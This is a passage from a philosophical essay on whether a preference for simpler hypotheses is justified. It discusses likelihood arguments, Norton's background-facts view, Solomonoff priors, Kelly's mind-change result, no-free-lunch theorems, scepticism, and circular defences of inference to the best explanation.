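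The formula also shows when the argument fails. If *a* equals *b*, the cause makes no difference to the effects and the advantage is zero. It is also zero if *c* is 0 or 1, since a cause that is certain to be present would be present in both places anyway. If only one of the two effects occurs, the evidence favours separate causes by the same amount. The advantage can reverse if the common cause makes one effect more probable and the other less, or if separate causes are much more frequent than common ones. And if the separate causes tend to occur together, finding both effects is less of a coincidence. Sober's best-known counterexample is that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the centuries. Any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated, so we don't need a common cause to explain the correlation.

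Huemer changes the example of the lamp to show that simplicity isn't what matters. You leave the lamp and computer on, go to Hawaii for six months, and find them off when you return. A power failure is still a simpler explanation than a burned-out bulb and a crashed computer, because it is one cause instead of two. But power failures are short. If one lasting two hours happened at a random time while you were away, the chance that you would return during it would be roughly one in 2,000. The bulb and computer would stay off no matter when they had failed. The evidence now favours the two separate faults, and Huemer observes that nobody would want to give the power failure a little extra credence for being simpler.

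### Simplicity as a stand-in for background facts

In the lamp example, we rely on knowing how long power failures last. In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, Norton (2021) argues that every good appeal to simplicity works like this. On his view, when a scientist says she prefers a hypothesis because it is simpler, she is relying on facts about her subject that would take much longer to state. Norton credits Sober with the same view and quotes his summary from 1988: "Appeal to simplicity is a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory."

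One of his examples is a trail of alternating left and right footprints on a smooth beach. We assume that one bird walked across the sand. But perhaps a one-legged bird hopped along leaving the left prints, and a second followed it, leaving the right ones at the correct spacing. Or perhaps a flock of one-legged birds each touched down once. If asked why we don't take these ideas seriously, we might say that one bird is the simplest explanation.

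Further along, dozens of trails cross each other in all directions. Almost everyone would believe a flock made them, although one bird could have done so by walking, flying to another spot and walking again. Positing one bird is simpler if we are counting birds, and even seems to follow from Isaac Newton's rule that we should admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain what we see. But we know that flocks often leave tracks like these and a single bird hardly ever does, just as we know that one-legged birds are rare and don't follow each other in step. These facts explain both our judgements, whereas a preference for fewer birds explains only the first.

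Newton's own examples support Norton too. Newton assigned the same cause to the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun, which was simpler but false, since the sun shines by nuclear fusion. Norton says the inference looked safe to Newton because he assumed that hardly anything except burning could produce such intense light. That assumption was the mistake, and thinking harder about parsimony would not have exposed it.

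If Norton is right, premise 3 concerns a rule that our belief in the single bird doesn't need. He agrees that no one can justify a general rule that the simpler of two adequate hypotheses is more likely to be true, because he thinks there is no such rule. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, also argues against the claim that a more parsimonious theory is more probable, other things being equal. On Norton's view, our belief depends instead on facts about birds, which anyone can check.

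Norton's examples can't establish that *every* good appeal to simplicity is like this, though the coin fits his view quite well. The fair coin's advantage depended on what we assumed about the other coins, and in the factory this was a matter of record. A more serious difficulty is that the background facts are also conclusions from evidence. We believe that one-legged birds are rare everywhere because they have been rare wherever anyone has looked. Somebody could propose that they are common on all the beaches nobody has visited, and we would need a reason to reject that too. We might find one in further facts about how birds develop or survive, but the same person can propose a rival to those. Norton's account works well for someone who already knows a lot about the world, but it has the same trouble with Descartes's demon as Lange's defence of explanatory qualities does.

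### Philosophical theories

Philosophers often say that their theories deserve belief because they are simple, and cite science in support. Physicalists make this claim against dualists. Nominalists, who deny that there are universals (properties such as redness that exist in addition to red things), make it against realists. Huemer argues that these philosophers can't use scientists' reasons for preferring simple theories.

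Huemer examines four reasons for valuing parsimony in science. One is the past success of scientific method, and two concern the prior probabilities of simple theories. The fourth, which he favours, is the likelihood argument that explains the case of the coin. Applying it to the mind means asking how much freedom dualists and physicalists each have to fit the evidence, mainly correlations between experiences and brain events. Dualists explain these correlations by positing laws that connect the two, and can choose whatever laws fit. Physicalists say that mental states are physical states or depend entirely on them, but they can choose *which* physical states to fit the same correlations. Physicalism posits fewer basic kinds of thing, but according to Huemer it is no less flexible, so the correlations don't favour it.

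One might object that physicalism takes a risk that dualism doesn't, because physicalists would be in trouble if neuroscientists found brain events that had no physical cause. Huemer answers that physicalists could posit an undiscovered physical cause. He adds that a theory gets credit only for evidence that people have gathered, and that nobody has yet found a complete physical explanation of what happens in the brain.

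A physicalist can reasonably reply that evidence can favour physicalism even if no finding would refute it, as long as brain events without known physical causes would be less probable if physicalism were true. Each time neuroscientists find a physical cause, physicalism becomes a little more plausible relative to any form of dualism that expects the mind to intervene, even if the complete explanation is a long way off. Huemer allows that findings in either direction could make one of the theories less plausible. I think the reply succeeds against dualists who expect the mind to intervene, but not against those who hold that experiences have no effects on the brain, since they expect exactly the same brain events as physicalists do. Neuroscience gives physicalists no advantage over this second group, so they are left with the claim that one kind of thing is simpler than two.

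McIntyre reaches a conclusion similar to Huemer's by considering noise in data. Scientists have good evidence that simpler models predict better, because complex ones fit the noise in their data. But philosophers' data are largely intuitions about cases, which McIntyre thinks are not noisy in the relevant way. If intuitions mislead us, they are usually biased in one direction, and choosing a simpler theory doesn't correct that bias. If a set of scales always reads two kilograms too heavy, the smoothest curve through its readings will also be two kilograms too high.

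Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, notes that Huemer and Sober both reached such negative conclusions, but argues that simplicity can still be a virtue in some philosophical disputes. The likelihood argument doesn't rule this out. If a philosophical theory made a riskier claim than its rival about something we could observe, and the claim turned out to be right, the theory would deserve the same credit as a scientific one. Huemer's case is strongest where both sides can accommodate anything we might find.

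### Ties that remain

The likelihood argument does not justify preferring the simpler hypothesis when its rival makes everything we have observed equally probable and nothing else we know favours either. Someone who has seen only the tosses, and knows nothing about how people make or toss coins, has no reason yet to believe that the coin is fair rather than that it has two biases that cancel. The same applies to preferring Harman's rule F(X) = 2X to its contrived rival, physicalism to a dualism on which experiences have no effects, and the ordinary world to Descartes's demon. It also applies to preferring the green hypothesis to the grue one, at least if the grue hypothesis comes with equally contrived versions of what we know about minerals.

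AIC doesn't help with these pairs. It might give us a reason to *use* the simpler of two models when the other has more parameters to estimate, but these rivals have no parameters left to estimate, or make the same predictions about everything we can observe. In each case, anyone who thinks the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true needs a reason to give it a higher prior probability.

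## Reasons to prefer simplicity when the evidence is equal

Some philosophers hold that we can know by reasoning alone that simple hypotheses are more probable. Others try to derive this from the mathematics of probability, or prove only a weaker claim, such as that people who prefer simple hypotheses will change their minds less often.

### Simplicity as an a priori principle

The philosopher Richard Swinburne takes the most direct route. Cabrera quotes him as holding that "it is an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence of truth". An a priori principle is one that people can know without relying on experience, and an ultimate one doesn't rest on anything more basic. Swinburne still has an argument for accepting it, which goes roughly like this:

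1. Any set of data fits infinitely many theories that disagree about what will happen next.
2. We are justified in thinking some of these predictions far more probable than others.
3. Fit with the data and with background knowledge can't account for this, because people can design rivals that fit both.
4. So simplicity must account for it.
5. We can't learn from experience that simplicity is evidence of truth. Suppose simple theories have predicted better so far. This record fits the view that they always will, but also the view that they will do so only until next year, and to choose the first view is to rely on simplicity.
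6. So we must know a priori that simplicity is evidence of truth.

Swinburne therefore accepts premise 3 of the argument against relying on simplicity, that no independent check is possible, but rejects premise 4, that a standard justifies no belief if nobody can check it independently.

Swinburne's own argument depends mostly on step 2. An engineer who trusts her calculations will grant it, but a sceptic won't, because he doubts that such predictions are justified. Norton would reject step 3 because he thinks background facts, rather than simplicity, justify the predictions, but he may need a principle like Swinburne's to rule out contrived rivals to those facts. Other philosophers defend the principle more briefly. Ted Poston regards simplicity as intrinsically relevant to what we should believe, and Theodore Sider appeals to the intuition that it tracks truth. As Cabrera observes, this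 won't convince anyone who already doubts the principle.

If the principle is true, it applies to every tie, including the one between the ordinary world and Descartes's demon. But we can't apply it without specifying the kind of simplicity. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could accept Swinburne's sentence and still expect blue emeralds. *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?* says that constraints of this sort on prior probabilities are difficult to defend with any generality.

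### Probabilities that can't add up to more than one

Two of the reasons Huemer examined are attempts to derive a preference for simplicity from arithmetic. The first starts from the fact that there is a limit to how simple a hypothesis can be but none to how complex. Suppose we sort infinitely many incompatible hypotheses into levels of complexity, with finitely many at each level. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most a million of them can have a prior of one in a million or more. Every hypothesis more complex than all of these must have a prior below one in a million. The same reasoning works for any other threshold, so the priors must approach zero as complexity increases without limit.

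It follows that any hypothesis with a prior above zero is more probable than all *sufficiently* complex rivals. Unfortunately, these rivals may be far more complex than any we will ever consider. Suppose there is one hypothesis at each level, and the prior at level *k* is

$$P(H_k) \approx \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2^{-|k-100|}.$$

The hypothesis at level 100 then has a prior of about 1/3, its two neighbours have 1/6 each, and the priors keep halving with each further step away from level 100. They add up to 1 and fall towards zero as *k* grows. But between level 1 and level 100, each step up in complexity doubles the prior. The hypothesis at level 100 is about 6 × 10²⁹ times as probable as the simplest one, and only hypotheses at level 200 or above are less probable than the simplest.

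We could also put the peak at level one billion, which is more complex than any hypothesis anyone will write down. A person with that prior would meet the requirement that priors eventually fall, but would still favour the more complex hypothesis in every choice she faced.

The argument has little to do with simplicity, because priors must fall towards zero along *any* infinite list of incompatible hypotheses, such as a list ordered by length in the language of "grue" and "bleen". It assumes very little and applies to untestable hypotheses as much as to testable ones, but we can't use it to determine which of two particular hypotheses is more probable.

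### Complex hypotheses are more numerous

The second argument is that each complex hypothesis should get less probability because there are more complex hypotheses than simple ones. If we give every level of complexity an equal share of the probability, and divide that share equally among the hypotheses at that level, then each hypothesis at a more complex level gets less.

To test this, consider a door whose code has between one and four digits. There are two ways of treating the possibilities equally:

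| Digits | Number of codes | Prior of each code if all lengths are equally likely | Prior of each code if all codes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1/40 | 1/11,110 |
| 2 | 100 | 1/400 | 1/11,110 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/11,110 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1/40,000 | 1/11,110 |

Suppose someone has chosen a code of one to four digits. Whether 7 is more probable than 7294 depends on how she chose. If she picked a length at random and then a code of that length, 7 is a thousand times as probable. If she picked at random from all 11,110 codes, the two are equally probable. But nobody knows of any process that chose the laws of nature, let alone one that began by choosing how complex they would be. Giving each hypothesis an equal share of the probability seems as impartial as giving each level of complexity an equal share, and it removes the preference for simplicity.

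With infinitely many levels, equal shares are impossible anyway, because they would add up to more than 1 however small they were. The shares must eventually shrink, but as we have just seen, they could first grow over any finite number of levels.

The argument makes a preference for complexity harder to defend. For a particular four-digit code to be more probable than a particular one-digit code, four-digit codes as a group would have to be more than a thousand times as probable as one-digit codes. But someone who gives each level a share of the probability in proportion to the number of codes in it has no preference either way.

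Even if each level gets an equal share of the probability, the conclusion is weaker than IBE requires, because a hypothesis can be more probable than each of its rivals without being probably true. With equal shares, the code 7 is more probable than any particular longer code, but the chance that the code has more than one digit is still three in four.

Counting possibilities may even favour the sceptic. Rinard argued that there are more ways for our experience of the external world to mislead than to be accurate. If each way is equally probable, experience is probably misleading. A defender of the ordinary world could assign it a large probability and divide the rest among the sceptical hypotheses, but would need to explain why.

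### Weighting hypotheses by program length

In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that depends on the length of computer programs. Imagine that we toss a fair coin repeatedly and feed the results to a universal computer as the zeros and ones of a program. The probability that the tosses spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. The prior probability of a sequence of data *x* is the probability that the computer prints something beginning with *x*:

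$$M(x) = \sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program *p* that has this result, except those that only add bits to the end of another program in the sum. To get the probability that the next bit is 1, we divide the prior of *x* followed by 1 by the prior of *x*. Sequences with short programs have higher priors, so the method gives a higher probability to whichever continuation makes the whole sequence easier to compress.

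If we apply the same weights to hypotheses, each extra bit halves the prior. The green hypothesis took 10 bits in language A and the grue hypothesis took 14, so the prior favours green emeralds by 16 to 1. In language B, the green hypothesis took 11 bits and the grue hypothesis took 1, so the prior favours grue emeralds by 1,024 to 1. The invariance theorem limits how much description lengths can differ between any two given languages, but it doesn't help us choose between the languages.

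*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claims that Solomonoff's prior nevertheless solves the old problem of how to choose prior probabilities. The main support is a theorem Solomonoff proved in 1978. Suppose the penalty for each prediction, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came next, so that a fifty-fifty guess has a penalty of 1 and a correct prediction made with certainty has a penalty of 0. If a source with prior weight *W* generates the data, then over an infinite series of predictions, the expected total penalty for Solomonoff's method is at most −log₂ *W* more than for someone who knew the true probabilities. If *W* is 2<sup>−14</sup>, the expected excess is at most 14 bits in total, so the predictions must converge on the true probabilities.

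Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sets out an argument that many writers have drawn from Solomonoff's work. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable. If sound, it would justify Occam's razor by mathematics alone.

Sterkenburg's objection concerns the phrase "essentially every case". It means every case in which the source of the data is *effective*, roughly that a computer could calculate its probabilities or approach them from below. He uses a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter to show that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian predictors that give some weight to every effective source and none to any other, with the weights assigned in any effective way. The argument is therefore circular, because the predictors already assume that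 the source is effective and are shown to be reliable only if it is.

Convergence does not depend on a preference for simplicity. The bound of −log₂ *W* on excess loss holds for any Bayesian who spreads her prior over a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Suppose one person prefers complexity and holds the prior that peaked at level 100, while another prefers simplicity and holds a prior that starts at 1/2 and halves at every level. If the simplest hypothesis is true, the bound is about 101 bits for the first person and 1 bit for the second. If the hypothesis at level 100 is true, the bounds are about 1.6 bits and 100 bits. Both people's predictions converge in either case, and each has the tighter bound when her prior gives the true hypothesis more weight than the other person's does.

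Solomonoff's defenders sometimes acknowledge that simplicity is an assumption. The guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* lists Occam's razor among the ingredients of his prior, and notes that one could use any prior that decreases with complexity.

A more modest defence is possible. Hans Reichenbach conceded that nobody could prove that induction works, but hoped to show that it works if any method does. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers a version of this idea for prediction. It averages the predictions of every method that a computer could carry out, giving more weight to methods that have done well so far. Whatever the data, the average does worse than any given method in the collection by at most a fixed amount, so it does well if any of them does.

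However, no computer could carry out the averaging. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that a computable predictor can't learn every computable pattern. Given such a predictor, we can write a sequence by always choosing a bit to which it assigned a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictions are, but the predictor will never learn to predict it. Solomonoff's approach avoids Putnam's proof by relaxing the computability requirement, but Sterkenburg gives a similar proof that Solomonoff's predictors fail even the relaxed requirement.

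We might use computable approximations instead, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this undermines the usual reply to the objection that the choice of universal computer is arbitrary. Defenders reply that predictions based on different choices will converge, but computable approximations don't always converge.

These theorems give us no reason to reject Descartes's demon, because they concern predictions of data, and the demon hypothesis predicts the same data as the ordinary-world hypothesis. Solomonoff's weights may favour the ordinary world, but successful predictions can't show that this weighting is correct.

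### Changing one's mind less often

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends a preference for simplicity without claiming that simple hypotheses are more probable. He argues that preferring simpler hypotheses minimises the number of times we may have to change our minds before reaching the truth.

Suppose a machine contains a finite number of marbles and releases them at unpredictable intervals. Two scientists, Ada and Ben, are trying to work out how many it will release in total. They can never be certain they have seen the last one, because the next could take years. We require only that their answers eventually settle on the correct number, whatever it is.

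Ada always gives the simplest answer, which is the number of marbles she has seen. Ben is more adventurous and begins by answering "one" before any have appeared. If no marbles come out, he must eventually retreat to "none", because otherwise he would never get the right answer about an empty machine. But as soon as he retreats, a marble may come out and force him back to "one". If he follows Ada's policy after that, the most times each may have to change their answer is as follows:

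| Marbles in the machine | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

Kelly proves a general version of this result for problems where the effects that reveal complexity may take arbitrarily long to appear. Anyone whose method is guaranteed to reach the truth eventually risks an extra change of mind if she adopts a more complex answer than the evidence requires.

The theorem compares worst cases. If the machine releases its only marble on the first morning, Ben never changes his answer and Ada changes hers once. Kelly makes no assumption about how often this happens, so the theorem can't show that Ada's current answer is probably right. She has a reason to follow her policy, but not yet a reason to believe the answer it gives her today. Van Fraassen could accept the theorem and still hold that simplicity is a reason to use a theory rather than to believe it.

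Kelly's approach helps with Harman's rule F(X) = 2X. Someone who responded to each new reading by choosing another contrived rule would never settle on the plain one, even if it were true. But the approach can't help with permanent underdetermination, because it requires a method that is certain to reach the truth. We would have the same experiences in the ordinary world as in the demon's, so any method would give the same answers in both and never settle on the truth in at least one of them. A person could also believe in either world all her life without having to change her mind.

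### No-free-lunch theorems

Some results in machine learning seem to show that no preference among patterns could be better than any other. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the first of these *no-free-lunch theorems* in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not each morning. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Someone predicts each bowl from the previous ones using a rule such as "expect the same as yesterday".

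Any such rule makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is because each morning's prediction, whatever it is, is correct in half of the histories still possible. If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average, so "expect the opposite of yesterday" does as well as "expect the same". Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, which would mean that a preference for simple patterns is no better than a preference for complicated ones.

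Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this conclusion depends on the unmotivated assumption that all histories are equally probable, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. After two bad bowls, only two histories remain, one in which the third bowl is bad and one in which it is tasty. If they are equally probable, the chance that the next bowl is bad is still one half, as it would be after a thousand bad bowls. A person who starts with this prior, like someone who treats every door code as equally likely, has already assumed that the past is no guide to the future, so she can't benefit from studying it.

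The theorems therefore leave open whether simplicity is a sign of truth, but they show that no rule can do well in every possible situation using data alone. Each rule needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some patterns over others that fit the data equally well, and a preference for simplicity is one such bias.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take a model from the user as well as data. The model might be the family of straight lines, and the algorithm searches it for a good hypothesis. Mathematicians can then prove that some algorithms use a model better than others. For example, choosing the line that makes the fewest errors on the data is better than choosing the line that makes the most. This justification is relative to the model, so the user still needs a reason for choosing straight lines, which might come from knowledge of the subject. Like Norton's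 account, this justification does not help against Descartes's demon.

Recent work on neural networks has revived hope for a more general justification. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's parameters at random and looked at which functions it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often, in roughly the proportions Solomonoff's formula would suggest if we measured description length with a common compression algorithm. If real data also tend to have short descriptions, this tendency could help explain why trained networks do well on new cases. Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring the connection with Solomonoff's theory.

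Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that the theory can add much. Every method of prediction favours short descriptions in *some* language, so we learn little by calling a bias a preference for simplicity until we ask which data it suits. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly warns that the name "Occam" can make a special assumption about which models are good look like a general principle of method. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from the same point, that statisticians of both main schools fall short without an inductive bias, but its title states a more ambitious conclusion. Anyone who adopts universal induction still has to choose a universal computer, and Sterkenburg suspects that arguments for a particular choice would just be arguments for a particular bias.

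### Whether the ordinary world is simpler than a deceiver

Jonathan Vogel argued in 1990 that we should believe in the ordinary world because it explains our experiences more simply than a deceiver would. A sceptic who says only that a demon causes our experiences hasn't explained why we have these experiences rather than others, even though one demon seems simpler than a universe full of rocks and trees. To match the ordinary explanation, he has to add details. He might say that a computer produces our experiences and stores a record for every rock and tree, listing its shape and position.

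Vogel thinks that this detailed story needs more laws than the ordinary one. In the ordinary world, we never find two rocks in the same place because two solid objects can't be in the same place. Two records in a computer could list the same position, so the sceptic must add a rule to prevent it. A round rock also looks and rolls as it does partly because of its shape. A record that lists a rock as "round" isn't itself round, so the computer needs instructions for producing the right experiences. The sceptic's story therefore has as many records as there are rocks and trees, plus the extra rules.

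The sceptic can dispute this verdict by choosing another measure of simplicity. If only minds exist, there is one basic kind of thing instead of two, so the demon hypothesis is simpler in the kinds of thing it posits. Vogel could answer that the demon's plans would have to be as intricate as the world they imitate. Program length seems to support this answer. If the demon works out what would happen in an ordinary world and then produces the matching experiences, the shortest program for the demon will probably contain a program for the ordinary world and some extra code. If the extra code takes 20 bits, Solomonoff's method gives the ordinary world about a million times more weight. But as with grue, someone could design a computer language in which the demon has the shorter program.

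The sceptic would do better to grant that the ordinary world is simpler and ask why that makes it more probable. Vogel can't cite the past success of simple explanations, because the demon could have produced all our evidence of that success. He could answer with Swinburne's principle, but Swinburne's argument for it assumes that we are justified in thinking some predictions more probable than others. A sceptic who doubts that there are any rocks and trees has no reason to grant that assumption.

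## Whether a standard that supports itself can justify belief

Swinburne thinks that simplicity can justify beliefs even if nobody can check it independently, contrary to premise 4 of the argument against relying on simplicity. Many philosophers reject the premise because they think a person may use a standard to argue for that same standard. Their critics answer that this is like finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

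### The track record of simple theories

People often defend simplicity by saying it has worked. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Einstein thought that experience so far justified the belief that nature is "the realisation of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas". Naomi Oreskes and other earth scientists disagreed in 1994. They saw little empirical evidence that simple accounts are more likely to be true, and thought scientists had largely inherited their commitment to simplicity from seventeenth-century theology.

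We can't settle this by listing simple theories that succeeded. Cabrera reports Sober's complaint that we remember grand successes such as general relativity and forget the elegant theories that scientists abandoned. Suppose scientists proposed 300 simple theories and 50 complex ones, and 30 of the simple theories and 10 of the complex ones succeeded. Three quarters of the successful theories would be simple, even though only 10 per cent of the simple theories succeeded, compared with 20 per cent of the complex ones. Cabrera knows of no study that has counted the failures as well as the successes. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell claimed that no theory that had unified such different kinds of fact as Newton's had ever turned out to be false, but physicists later found that Newton's own theory was false.

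Even if historians do the count properly and find that simple theories have succeeded far more often, Swinburne's objection remains. The record fits equally well with the hypothesis that simple theories will tend to fail from now on, and dismissing that hypothesis as contrived relies on simplicity. So the track record supports simplicity only for someone who already prefers simple hypotheses. The background facts that Norton recommends don't help, because we learned from past observation that dates make no difference to the success of theories, and that too could change today.

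The record could still be useful to someone who already trusts induction. She might learn that simple theories succeed more often in physics than in biology, which would help settle the disagreement between Weinberg and Crick. The philosopher Wesley Salmon made a similar proposal, that the prior probability of a hypothesis should be our best estimate of how often hypotheses of its kind succeed.

### Premise-circular and rule-circular arguments

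An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is one of its premises, and *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. Suppose a lawyer concludes that a witness is honest from three premises: he is honest, honest people describe themselves truthfully, and he describes himself as honest. Her argument is premise-circular. If she instead follows the rule "believe whatever this witness tells you", she needs only the true premise that he calls himself honest, and her argument is rule-circular.

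The track-record argument is rule-circular. Its premise is a fact about the history of science, but we rely on the preference for simplicity to draw a conclusion from that fact.

A rule-circular argument can be informative, because using a rule can give us evidence against it. A woman who relies on her memory may remember many occasions on which it deceived her. If she remembers few, she has some evidence that her memory is reliable, though less than a diary would give her. A lawyer who asks someone whether he is honest learns nothing when he says yes, because a liar would say the same.

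J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard draw a further distinction, which Cabrera describes in his review of McCain and Poston's collection. They call an argument narrowly rule-circular if it uses a rule to support itself, and widely rule-circular if it uses one rule to support another from the same general framework. They think narrow circularity always makes an argument defective but wide circularity needn't. So we might hope to support IBE inductively, by observing that it has usually led to the truth. Ruth Weintraub objects that we often use IBE to infer things nobody can observe, so we can't check how often those inferences were right. Carter and Pritchard add that induction already relies on explanatory considerations, at least implicitly. If they are right, the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts IBE.

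### Boyd and Psillos's defence of IBE

Scientific realists, who believe that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, often defend their view with a remark by Hilary Putnam. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* quotes him as saying in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle". Richard Boyd, and later Psillos, developed this *no-miracles argument* into a defence of IBE itself. It goes roughly as follows:

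1. Scientists' methods are very good at producing successful predictions.
2. These methods depend on accepted theories. An astronomer who measures the temperature of a star, for example, relies on theories about light.
3. The best explanation of the methods' success is that the theories are approximately true.
4. Scientists arrived at those theories by IBE.
5. So IBE tends to lead to approximately true theories.

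Step 3 is itself an inference to the best explanation, so the argument is rule-circular. Arthur Fine objected that it begs the question, since people who doubt realism do so because they doubt that explanatory success is a sign of truth. David Hilbert had required proofs of a mathematical system's consistency to use only methods more secure than the system's own, and Fine thought that a defence of scientists' methods should meet a similar requirement. Larry Laudan, as Gorham (1996) reports, objected that the argument affirms the consequent. If realism is true, science will succeed, and science does succeed, but it doesn't follow that realism is true.

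Laudan is right that the conclusion doesn't follow deductively, but neither does Semmelweis's conclusion about infection. Realists claim only that the truth of our theories is the best explanation of their success. Fine's objection is harder to answer. Psillos replies that the argument is merely rule-circular, and that a rule need only be reliable to justify a belief. If IBE is reliable, the argument applies a good rule to true premises, so we are justified in accepting its conclusion.

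The argument also has problems that don't depend on its circularity. Colin Howson objected in 2000 that it ignores base rates. Suppose scientists consider 1,000 theories, of which 20 are true, and that all the true theories but only 5 per cent of the false ones make successful predictions. Then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed. Any particular false theory is unlikely to succeed, but only 29 per cent of the successful theories are true. Psillos has replied that we can sometimes properly ignore base rates. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, finds this defence inadequate. The base rate here is a prior probability, and nobody can find it by counting true theories without first deciding which theories are true.

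Other critics think that Boyd and Psillos try to prove too much. Busch argues in *No new miracles, same old tricks* (2008) that the argument for the reliability of scientists' methods depends on the older argument for the truth of particular theories, so it is no better supported. In *The no miracles intuition and the no miracles argument* (2011), Worrall prefers Henri Poincaré's modest view and thinks that any more ambitious argument was bound to fail. *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism* starts from Psillos's own principle that philosophers should use only the methods scientists use. It argues that scientists do not accept explanations that predict nothing new and unify nothing, and that realism is such an explanation. In *The scope and limits of the no miracles argument* (2011), Psillos revised parts of his account but still defended it as a way of justifying IBE.

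### A rival who prefers complexity

If a rule may support itself, we should ask which other rules can do so. Suppose that Cora always believes the most complex of the available hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. We point out that complex theories have a terrible record. She agrees, and considers two hypotheses:

- Complex theories tend to fail.
- Complex theories tended to fail until today, and will tend to succeed from now on.

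Both fit the record. By her rule, she should believe the second because it is more complex, so she concludes that her rule will be reliable from now on. Her reasoning is the same as our defense of simplicity, with the preference reversed. If complex theories keep failing, she can repeat the argument with a later date.

Weintraub makes the same point about *counter-induction*, the rule of expecting the next case to differ from previous ones. Counter-induction has usually failed, so by its own rule it will succeed next time.

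Psillos can answer that Cora's rule doesn't justify her belief because it is unreliable, while our rule is reliable and does justify our beliefs. If he is right about what justification requires, premise 4 is false, because a standard could justify beliefs even if nobody could check it independently. But then whether simplicity justifies beliefs depends on whether it is reliable, which is what we were trying to find out. Cora can also adopt Psillos's theory of justification and say that her rule is the reliable one.

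Philosophers also dispute whether reliability is enough to justify a belief. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against his having this power. Through it, Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was unjustified because, from Norman's point of view, it was no better than a guess. People who agree will think that a preference for simplicity needs more than reliability to justify belief. Others point out that small children seem to have justified beliefs about what they see long before they can give any reason to trust their eyesight.

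Even if reliability is enough to justify belief, we have to say which rule must be reliable. When Le Verrier posited Neptune, his inference fit the rule of choosing the best explanation, but also the rules of choosing the best explanation in astronomy and choosing the one with the fewest new planets. These rules may have very different success rates. Epistemologists call the difficulty of deciding which rule to assess the generality problem. Newman argues in *NMA Reliabilism and a Methodological Version of the Generality Problem* that realists can solve it only by assuming that there could be a unique rule of IBE, which would make their argument premise-circular. The problem is especially awkward for simplicity, because each way of measuring simplicity gives a different rule.

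### Induction, deduction and perception

David Hume raised the same difficulty for induction in the eighteenth century. When we expect bread to nourish us because it always has, we assume that the future will resemble the past. We can't prove this by logic, since we can suppose without contradiction that bread will stop being nourishing tomorrow. And if we argue that the future will resemble the past because it always has, we are using induction to justify induction.

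Lewis Carroll described a similar problem for deduction in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise grants that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are each equal to some third thing, but he doesn't see why he should conclude that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks him to also grant that if these two premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The tortoise grants this and asks why he should accept the conclusion now. Achilles adds another premise, and this goes on indefinitely. However many premises the tortoise grants, he still has to draw the conclusion from them, and any argument that he is entitled to do so would also require him to draw a conclusion.

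Davey (2023), in *On inferring explanations and inference to the best explanation*, similarly thinks that the evidence can justify us in believing an explanation without any general rule. If so, a detective doesn't need a rule about simplicity that others could challenge. But Davey's view doesn't help us answer Cora, who could also claim that the evidence by itself justifies her conclusions.

In 1986, William Alston examined the argument that our senses are reliable because they have been right in many cases. For example, we thought there was a cup on the table, and there was. But we know the cup was there because we looked at it or touched it. Alston called such arguments *epistemically circular*, because we can be justified in believing their premises only by relying on the source we are trying to defend. He thought the argument could still justify its conclusion if our senses are in fact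 reliable. He also recognized that a crystal-ball gazer could defend her practice in the same way, by consulting the ball to see whether it had been right.

Premise 4 therefore implies that induction, deduction and perception justify no beliefs, which is a good reason to reject the premise as it stands. If the premise were true, we would also not be justified in believing the conclusion of the argument against simplicity, because we reached it by deduction.

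A critic could exempt these three methods, but he has to explain how simplicity differs from them. He might point out that people mostly agree about what they see and about which simple arguments are valid, but disagree about how to measure simplicity. That disagreement matters most when different measures favour different hypotheses. Rinard describes an idealist who believes only in experiences and the laws that connect them. The idealist posits fewer things and fewer kinds of thing than someone who believes in rocks and trees, and he needs no laws linking physical events to experiences, so his theory is simpler by these measures. Vogel's comparison with a deceiver doesn't settle the matter, since the idealist doesn't posit a deceiver.

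However, induction has the same problem. The claim that the future will resemble the past is no clearer than the claim that the world is simple until someone says in which respects, and speakers of the language with "grue" would choose different respects from ours. Disagreement about how to measure simplicity gives us a reason not to rely on it when sensible measures conflict, but not to distrust it everywhere while continuing to trust induction.

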